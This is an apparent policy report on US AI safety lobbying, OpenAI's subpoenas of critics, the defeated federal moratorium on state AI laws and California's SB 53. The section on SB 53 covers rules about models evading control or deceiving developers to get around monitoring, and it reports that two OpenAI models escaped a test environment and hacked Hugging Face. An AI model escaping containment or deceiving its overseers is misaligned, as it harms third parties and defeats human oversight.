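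In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as President Trump's AI adviser, made a stronger accusation, writing that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" and was using fear to achieve regulatory capture, or bend the rules to its own advantage. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported the remarks. The next month, Sacks said that Open Philanthropy had funded a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI, and cited polls in which the Chinese were far more optimistic about AI than Americans.

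Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that much of its work promotes scientific progress and that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks of AI. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei also rejected Sacks's account and aligned Anthropic with Vice President JD Vance's call for beneficial AI.

The record weighs against the claim that Anthropic caused the state bills. In 2024 the company pushed for a weaker version of SB 1047 and never fully endorsed the bill. The strictest requirements in the later laws also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which includes Anthropic but not most startups.

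Anthropic could still benefit. Revanur says Encode's most effective method is to find something that a couple of AI companies already do voluntarily and make it compulsory for the rest. A company that already publishes detailed safety plans has less to change than a rival that does not, which gives it a commercial advantage. Anthropic would have that advantage even if it had never spoken to the sponsors.

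ARI refuses corporate money, but it still has an indirect connection to Anthropic. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a legally separate organization that shares a leader with ARI. A legislator could reasonably want to know about this.

Sacks's polling argument is weaker. A difference between Chinese and American opinion does not show what caused it, and a six-figure advertising campaign around Washington could hardly have turned the United States against AI.

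Some parts of the movement are more grassroots than others. Encode gave up on being a mass volunteer organization. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that student volunteers could generate calls to Congress but rarely produced the political results she wanted. She also thought it was nearly impossible to honestly claim to speak for the public, because opinions about AI vary so much. Encode now brings in people with their own reasons to object, such as parents who blame a chatbot for a child's death and musicians worried about voice cloning. Donors concerned with catastrophic risk help pay for the staff who connect these people, but the complaints did not originate with the donors.

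The accusation of disguise is more convincing in Tennessee. Two national organizations run Tennesseans for AI Safety, which a voter could easily mistake for a local association. Conservatives also object to the funding on political grounds. The Washington Examiner notes that several of Encode's staff came from Democratic offices or left-of-center groups, and it quotes a conservative researcher's 2021 warning about liberal money in conservative institutions, though that warning was not about AI. Encode answers that it works with both parties, and it has promoted both the Republican Blackburn and the Democrat Pete Buttigieg.

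Industry has far more to spend. Meta alone reported spending more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, on all subjects, several times ARI's two-year grant of $3 million. Leading the Future had raised $125 million by the time of Revanur's interview. Trade groups such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress also lobby in the states, and both opposed Illinois's SB 315, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. Revanur says technology lobbyists have had 10 or 15 years to build relationships with legislators.

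The gap is smaller than it appears from those totals, however. The $50,000 spent in Nebraska was a considerable sum for lobbying in one state, and Public First Action said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million. The safety groups are no longer poor by the standards of public-interest lobbying, though the largest companies can still outspend them.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

The argument over funding reached the courts in 2025. Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to move from nonprofit control toward a for-profit structure. Encode also opposed the plan and had filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. In August, while California was still negotiating SB 53, OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and on Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

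Calvin described the episode publicly on October 10, after Newsom had signed the bill. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics. Calvin said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff, and that a question about Musk would have been easy to answer. But the subpoena covered much more. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who sides firmly with Encode, reprinted all nine requests in *OpenAI #15*. Several concerned Musk, Meta or the Future of Life Institute. One was for the name of every Encode funder, with the amounts and dates, and another was for all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

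Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoena routine. He argued that Encode had entered the lawsuit on a competitor's side without fully disclosing its funding, so OpenAI was entitled to ask whether a commercial rival was behind it. He said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower list, that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. According to The Decoder, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the San Francisco Standard that the company's critics kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them".

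OpenAI had some basis for asking about Musk, who had supported SB 1047 and had once given money to the Future of Life Institute. Kwon was also right that broad first requests are common. But neither point explains why OpenAI needed Encode's private communications about a pending bill for a case about OpenAI's corporate structure. OpenAI could have asked only about Musk's involvement in SB 53.

Encode was one of at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI that received subpoenas, according to Futurism, citing NBC News. Those subpoenaed included Johnston and the Midas Project, although neither had taken part in the Musk lawsuit. OpenAI asked them for their funding sources and all documents about OpenAI's governance. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee they had spoken to about the restructuring. Kwon replied that the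 Midas Project had campaigned for Musk's position, and noted that the subpoena it received did not mention SB 53.

The subpoenas produced little. Encode refused to hand over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never responded to Encode's objection. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that in late August a federal magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from inquiring further into Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the company and any role Meta had played in it. By the time Kwon replied to Calvin in October, the period for gathering evidence had closed.

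The dispute made Encode much better known. Revanur says Calvin's posts drew six million views. Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. But Revanur says the subpoenas also made Encode worry that legislators' messages would leak during the last weeks of negotiation. She had kept her public criticism mild because Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists in every state where the group worked. She later said the relationship had improved, and OpenAI endorsed Illinois's audit bill in 2026.

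### From transparency to a halt in development

The groups agree that companies should tell the public more about catastrophic risks, but they disagree about how much more the law should require. Encode favors passing modest rules first to prepare the way for stricter ones. Revanur thinks that SB 1047 may have been too ambitious too early and that even the word "liability" was politically toxic. She regards the laws in California and New York as first steps, valuable mainly because they give state governments the staff and experience to act quickly later. Encode wants a federal law to set stronger requirements than any state has passed and to give more resources to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body.

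ARI's program is broader and friendlier to the industry's growth. Its stated principles include maintaining America's lead in AI, "embracing transformation", avoiding regulatory capture, and matching rules to the level of risk. It works on present harms and national security as well as future dangers.

The Center for AI Policy's model bill required private audits and let a small federal office block the release of any new AI system that did not satisfy the office. The center also doubted the strategy of passing state laws, because the federal government can override them, while Congress rarely repeals federal laws.

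Of these organizations, the Future of Life Institute has called for the strictest limits on AI. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The ban would go further than the pause the institute called for in its 2023 letter, and much further than any law that requires companies to publish safety plans.

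Organizations that want a ban can still support a disclosure law, and they would lose alongside groups that want only disclosure if Congress barred the states from acting. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that people with very different goals are much easier to unite against a common enemy than behind a shared proposal. These groups have found it harder to agree on what they would accept from Congress in exchange for preemption.

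## The ten-year moratorium and its defeat in the Senate, May to July 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to preempt state AI laws. Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz made similar requests, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The trade group TechNet, whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. The idea seems to go back to Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024.

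In May 2025 Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed a ban on nearly all state regulation of AI, without national standards. He quickly won support from Republican leaders in both chambers and from the White House, according to *A view from DC*, a column published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Republicans put the ban in their budget reconciliation bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, which they could pass without any Democratic votes. Guthrie's committee advanced the ban on May 14 by 29 votes to 24, after Democrats tried to remove it.

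### What the House passed

The moratorium was part of Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1*. The section would have given the Commerce Department $500 million, partly to replace its old business software with commercial AI. It would also have barred every state and local government, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but officials could not have enforced them, or most existing ones, until 2035.

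The text did not define "regulating", and it defined the technology broadly. An AI system was any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that ran even partly on AI. The definition of an automated decision system covered even an ordinary credit score. It included any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produced a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, and materially influenced a human decision.

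The moratorium had two exceptions. The first covered laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI, make it easier to deploy, or speed its adoption by simplifying procedures such as permits and zoning. To qualify, such a law also could not impose substantive requirements on AI, such as rules on design, documentation or civil liability, unless federal law imposed the same requirement or the requirement came from a generally applicable law that treated AI and comparable non-AI systems alike. Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost and no higher than the fee for comparable systems.

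Because a law had to meet all of these conditions, the exception was narrower than it looked. A general consumer protection law treats AI like any other product, but its primary purpose is not to promote AI, so the exception, read literally, did not cover it. A state would have had to argue instead that such a law does not "regulate" AI.

The second exception covered any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. House Republicans added it, along with the phrase about interstate commerce, shortly before the floor vote, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. It would have let prosecutors keep enforcing criminal bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse images, but would not have protected a law like SB 1047, which relied mainly on civil penalties.

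The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for it and later said she had not known it contained the moratorium. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, she would otherwise have voted no, and that change alone would have defeated the bill.

### The patchwork argument

Supporters of the moratorium argued mainly that the states were creating a patchwork of inconsistent rules. About 1,000 AI bills had passed or were pending in states and localities, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. A company that sells hiring software nationwide might face different definitions and disclosure rules in each state. Startups have fewer lawyers than Google to handle these differences, and some small AI companies complained about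 the cost in letters to the administration. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a patchwork would be "a real mess" and make it very difficult to offer services.

Some conservatives added that companies tend to follow the strictest rules they face, which would let California and New York decide how AI works in Tennessee. Supporters also cited rivalry with China. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led the effort in the Senate. His committee argued in its talking points that the moratorium would keep states from "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation", according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

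Most of the 1,000 bills had not passed. Reason, a libertarian magazine, counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force. The consumer group Public Citizen thought the moratorium would preempt more than 200 state laws, probably because the moratorium's definitions also covered older laws that people had not thought of as AI laws. Arkansas, for instance, has restricted automatic telemarketing calls since 1981.

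That example comes from a list of threatened laws in *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, a release by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats. No state had a frontier AI law yet, and most of the laws on the list regulate particular uses of AI, such as setting rents, faking a candidate's voice or profiling consumers. Only a few put duties on the companies that develop AI, including two California laws on generative AI, which cover disclosing training data and labeling AI-made content, and Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems.

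The laws also rarely contradict one another. Obsolete asked the moratorium's supporters for examples of state AI rules that a company could not obey at the same time. Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation, but gave no examples of contradictory requirements. Still, 57 definitions are a nuisance, and a small company pays for legal advice even when the rules are compatible. Congress could have addressed that by standardizing definitions or exempting small companies, without a ten-year ban on enforcement.

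The comparison with China does not help either side much. China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and in June 2025 Chinese companies switched off image recognition in their chatbots during the national college entrance exams. Chinese companies were catching up with American ones despite this regulation, so regulation need not stop a country's progress, though they might have moved faster without it.

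The most damaging objection was that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of the moratorium's main backers in the House, had said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei sympathized with the wish for simpler rules, but wrote in The New York Times that the moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument". He thought AI might change the world fundamentally within two years, and that the moratorium would leave the country with neither state laws nor a federal policy when it did. The history of privacy law supports this worry. California passed a privacy law in 2018 despite similar warnings about a patchwork of state laws, and seven years later Congress still had not passed a national one.

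### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The House text was a plain ban with little connection to the budget, so it was unlikely to survive the Senate's Byrd rule. On June 5 Cruz released a new version that placed the moratorium inside the law governing BEAD, the broadband grant program, and added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the program. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reported that the new version replaced the House ban with a condition on the new money. The Center for American Progress later concluded that the ban in this draft still bound every state, even those that declined the money. The draft also dropped the House exception for criminal laws, which put at risk a new Utah law on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

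Some supporters of the moratorium disliked its link to broadband. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) welcomed a pause on state AI laws but warned that combining two unrelated policies could have unforeseen consequences, according to ICLE's *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium* (2025).

Cruz then tied the ban more closely to the grants, and on June 21 the Senate parliamentarian advised that it complied with the Byrd rule. The advice surprised both sides. Jason Van Beek, who had spent two decades as a senior Senate aide before joining the Future of Life Institute, told Obsolete that he had never seen anything like it. Opponents had expected the parliamentarian to remove the clause, but now they needed to win a vote.

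The text that Cruz's committee published on June 25 called the moratorium a "temporary pause". Cruz described it as voluntary, because only states that wanted part of the new $500 million would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. But the text let the Commerce Department take back BEAD grants from any state that was "not in compliance" with the pause, and it did not limit this power to the new money. In *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis for LawAI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) warned that a state could accept a small grant, break the pause by accident, and lose its entire share of the original $42.45 billion.

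Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the committee, thought the danger extended to states that refused the new money. She pointed out in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that every state would have to certify that it was complying with the pause. States had not yet passed their grants on to the companies that would build the networks, so the department could hold up all the money. Utah, which requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI, had $317 million at stake. If the department had divided the new money in the same proportions as the old, Utah would have gained less than $4 million.

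This reading became more plausible when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on social media that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws". In *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress observed that an optional program could do that only if every state joined, and that the most likely way to make them join was to threaten their existing grants.

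The parliamentarian reopened the question on June 26. Under the next day's text, a state would risk its existing grant only if it took some of the new money. This change kept the clause in the bill but made it much weaker against California and New York, which could afford to refuse the money. Montana's BEAD allocation equaled 22 percent of its state budget, compared with 0.3 percent for New York's, so Montana would have found it very hard to leave the program later. The moratorium might have bound mainly the states least likely to regulate AI.

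LawAI's researchers thought the moratorium broke the Byrd rule in another way, which the new text did not fix. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) argued that AI companies could probably sue to block a state law themselves, as airlines had done under the Airline Deregulation Act. A company's right to sue has little to do with the terms of a grant between the federal government and a state. The parliamentarian does not appear to have ruled on this point.

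### The coalition

By late June, the moratorium's opponents included people who agreed on little else. The table shows the largest joint letters against the ten-year version. Committee Democrats excerpted most of them in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

| Signers | Number | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| State lawmakers | 260, half of them Republicans | It would halt laws that protect consumers, patients and artists |
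| State attorneys general | 40, from both parties | It would wipe out reasonable efforts to prevent known harms |
| Republican governors | 17 | Congress was stripping states of power without a public debate |
| Civil society groups | 140 | People adopt new technology when companies answer for the harm it causes |

*On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (Blackburn, 2025) gives the number of attorneys general as 37. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most prominent Republican critic in the Senate. On June 18, she and Cantwell held a press briefing with their states' attorneys general, a Republican and a Democrat.

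The governors' letter probably mattered more to Republican senators than anything the civil society groups wrote. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, President Trump's press secretary in his first term, organized it. The governors said they supported the budget bill and Trump's vision of American dominance in AI, but not a clause that took away their power to protect their citizens. Their position let Republican senators oppose the moratorium without seeming to oppose the president.

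State legislators also objected to the moratorium on practical grounds. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from AI-related harms. The Texas legislature would not meet in regular session again for two years, so it could not quickly replace any protections Congress undid. Paxton wrote an open letter asking the Senate to remove the moratorium clause. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents both Republican- and Democratic-controlled legislatures, also opposed it.

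Parents whose children had died because of online harms also appealed to Congress, as PBS reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The Teamsters called the moratorium a disaster for working people, and the longshore workers' union wanted states to be able to regulate automation in ports and warehouses. The Center for Democracy & Technology and more than 50 other groups wrote about bias in automated decisions. Songwriters and the Writers Guild of America East joined the campaign in its last days.

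On the right, the Heritage Foundation's advocacy arm objected that the clause would override state efforts to curb "Big Tech's worst abuses" with no federal safeguards in their place. The Institute for Family Studies was most concerned about pornographic deepfakes. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had opposed the moratorium from early on and planned an amendment with Democrats to remove it. Greene said she would vote against the whole bill if it returned to the House with the moratorium. She was also one of the few politicians to mention anything like a loss of control over AI, saying she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

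The AI safety organizations mostly argued in the same terms as their allies. Encode's statement, which Senate Commerce Committee Democrats reprinted in *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, was about deepfake pornography and scams aimed at older people, and did not mention catastrophic risk. This was sensible lobbying, and Encode does work on deepfakes, but it makes the moratorium's defeat harder to count as support for frontier safety laws.

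Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) helped build the coalition, though Demand Progress organized the letter from 140 civil society groups. LawAI's work on the text reached people whom a safety group would not normally reach. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, quoted LawAI's finding about the $42.45 billion when explaining the danger to its readers.

The moratorium's supporters had money and the backing of the White House. American Edge, a lobbying group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, said it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements for the moratorium. The Financial Times reported that a lobbyist for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also pushed for it. But another technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the moratorium was a "fluke" that came mainly from Andreessen Horowitz. According to this lobbyist, the larger companies wanted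 the moratorium but feared that asking for it would look greedy.

### A five-year deal that lasted a day

Democrats and their independent allies held 47 Senate seats. If they all voted to strike the clause, they needed four Republicans for a majority. By the last week of June, Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had come out against it. Two more Republicans, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, had expressed concerns. Opponents feared that the majority leader, John Thune, would restore the clause in a final package of amendments that Republicans would feel obliged to support.

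Cruz needed to win back at least one of the four, and Blackburn's objections were the most specific. She wanted to protect state laws on child sexual abuse material and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the law against copying a musician's voice. On Sunday, June 29, the two senators announced a compromise that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and listed kinds of law states could still enforce, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Blackburn also hoped the deal would persuade Cruz to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited by Transformer.

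The laws on this list were exempt only if they could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models and systems. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), an analysis LawAI published that night, argued that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test. Nearly everything the law restricts is the output of AI systems, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies.

Arnold and Bullock argued against reading the condition as applying only to the last item in the list, common law. They said the comma between the list and the condition suggested that it applied to every item. They added that a condition for common law alone would have made little sense, because common law is so general that it could hardly burden AI disproportionately. They admitted that other readings were possible, but any company facing one of these laws could have asked a court to decide.

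Chilson disagreed, telling Reason that the longer list made the laws Blackburn cared about more likely to survive. Those laws may have been safer than under the previous draft, but Blackburn had wanted to be sure they were protected, and the new text could not guarantee that.

The coalition came out against the deal the next morning. More than 130 organizations argued in a new letter that laws written to address AI burden AI systems by design and so fell outside the exemptions. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the senators had not consulted it on the language. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, thought the new text was worse than the old in one way. The condition now applied to common law, so a company might escape an ordinary suit for fraud or negligence by calling the burden on its AI disproportionate. Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts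 Democrat, collected these statements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

Two Trump allies, his former chief strategist Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis, attacked the deal on Bannon's show and called Blackburn's office to try to change her mind. Davis says he also urged Trump not to endorse the deal.

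Late on Monday Blackburn withdrew her support. She said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy. The Senate was already voting on a long series of amendments to the budget bill. Blackburn offered one with Cantwell that would only strike section 40012.

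The Senate adopted the amendment early on July 1, by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium. The Senate passed the budget bill later that day by 51 votes to 50. The House accepted the Senate's version by 218 votes to 214, and Trump signed it on July 4, according to Inside Privacy.

### Who defeated the moratorium

The vote of 99 to 1 greatly overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to strike the clause he had defended for a month. He acknowledged that many fellow senators "would prefer not to vote on this matter", as *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reported, quoting The Hill. Once Blackburn left the deal, the amendment was going to pass. A Republican who voted against it would have gained nothing and would have given future opponents material for an advertisement accusing the senator of siding with technology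 companies against children.

The number of Republicans who opposed the moratorium while it could still pass is a better measure. Four of the 53 Republican senators had done so by the last week of June, and Susan Collins of Maine became the fifth when she joined Blackburn, Cantwell and Markey in offering the amendment. Two more had expressed concerns, and others may have objected privately. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, warned in November 2025 that the provision had failed because of bad drafting and the effort to satisfy the reconciliation rules, not because nearly all senators were against banning state AI laws.

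There is good evidence that the link to broadband backfired. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Republican opponents were mainly concerned about their own states' AI laws and the risk to popular internet grants. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) added that warnings about the full $42 billion brought closer scrutiny from the parliamentarian.

The best case for crediting the AI safety groups is that the drafting problems could defeat the bill only if somebody found them and told the right people in time. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, thought that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the work of Encode, ARI, LawAI and others. The timing supports him. LawAI published its analysis within hours of the deal, and by Monday the complaint about the "disproportionate burden" test was in statements from unions, children's groups and Bannon's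 show. Some of those groups have lawyers who might have found the problem on their own, but they had only about a day to do so.

Blackburn's own explanation, in an article about the vote, mentions copyright, copied voices, sexual images of children and the right of states to act when Congress has not. It does not mention biological weapons or losing control of AI. She had also accepted a five-year ban on most state AI laws, including any frontier safety law, while she believed her own priorities were safe. Hashim therefore called the result a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety, and bet that a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047 would have passed.

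That bet is plausible. A narrow moratorium would not have threatened the ELVIS Act, the Texas child-safety law or rules on robocalls, so most people who signed the letters would have had little reason to write. It might still have failed, because Paul objected to federal interference with state experiments in general, and Hawley objected to favors for technology companies.

The safety groups probably made a difference at the decisive moment by showing that the deal failed to protect things other people cared about. Bannon and Davis may have influenced Blackburn as much as the groups did. Her vote may not have been essential by the end, since Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Collins would have been enough if all four had held firm and every Democrat had joined them. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another group that lobbies on AI risk, told Woolf that around one in the morning everyone realized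 "the votes weren't there".

Cruz blamed "outside interests" and said that Trump had supported the five-year deal. Guthrie said that same week that he would look for another way to preempt state laws. Blackburn described her own Kids Online Safety Act as "federally preemptive legislation", so her objection was to removing state protections before federal ones existed rather than to preemption itself.

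The moratorium may also have lost the industry some allies among national Democrats. Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress had helped stop SB 1047 in 2024. A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete in June 2025 that it would now be harder for national Democrats to oppose a state AI bill, because Cruz and Trump had become the public faces of that position. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act earlier that month, and supporters feared that the state's two Democratic senators would press the governor to veto it. Neither senator had taken a position on the bill when Obsolete's article appeared.

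## California's SB 53, signed in September 2025

When the U.S. Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill on July 1, 2025, California's second frontier AI bill, SB 53, had passed only the state Senate, by 37 votes to 0 in May. Over the summer, its author, Scott Wiener, and the groups sponsoring it dropped outside audits from the bill and cut its maximum fine by 90%. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on September 29. It was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its definitions also matter outside California because the law inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, as Ziosi and colleagues note.

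### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) count toward the total, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

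Every frontier developer has a few basic duties, but most of the law applies only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue does not have to come from AI, so a small laboratory owned by a large corporation counts as large. An independent startup with revenue below the threshold does not, even if it spends a billion dollars of its investors' money on training.

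By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

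- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. Because the harm must come from one incident, thousands of separate small frauds would not qualify, whatever their total cost.

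The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces this approach to Newsom's expert group, which had urged lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people already face from older tools such as search engines. A search engine can point someone to papers on dangerous pathogens, but a frontier model might combine the information and guide the person through making a pathogen.

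The Chamber of Progress called the definition vague and argued that companies could be investigated over what a model might enable rather than anything it had done, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). Any law about risk has this problem to some degree, but it matters less in SB 53 than it would have in SB 1047, because SB 53 does not forbid companies to build or release risky models. A company violates SB 53 by failing to publish or report required information, misleading people about the risk, or ignoring its own safety plan.

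### The published framework and the reports on each model

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it reviews those measures before releasing the model or using it extensively internally. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside evaluators, the response to safety incidents, and the internal management meant to ensure that the company follows the framework.

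The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. According to the Assembly committee, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore comply with a weak plan. It must review the plan at least once a year. It may lower its own standards, but if it makes a material change to the plan, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

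Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report is little more than a product description, with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in the model card it would have published anyway. Developers may publish the report when they release the model, so outsiders have no guaranteed time to read it and object beforehand.

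Companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and, where they can do so safely, describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

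None of these public reports covers a model that a company uses only internally. A developer might use its most capable model to write code or do AI research for months before releasing it. Large developers must therefore send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier draft would have made the assessments public.

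### Reporting incidents

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office is required to review only the developers' reports.

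The law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about also counts. The only category that requires no injury or damage is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

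The law therefore doesn't require a company to report the theft of a model's weights, however dangerous the model, until someone is hurt. The Assembly committee lists this narrowing among the changes made to satisfy opponents. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California law didn't require the break-in to be reported, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

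### Whistleblowers, fines and the attorney general

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

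SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover an engineer outside the risk team. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The final amendments removed protection for outside contractors, even though companies often rely on contractors to test models.

Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer faces them if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

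For a company at the $500 million threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is negligible. Bad publicity and the prospect of a state lawsuit probably deter them more. But the attorney general first has to learn of a violation, and without audits this depends largely on employees, outside watchdogs and the companies' own documents. The state justice department had asked for eight staff and about $2 million a year to carry out an earlier version of the bill, which would also have sent it the incident reports.

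### Federal substitutes and a ban on local rules

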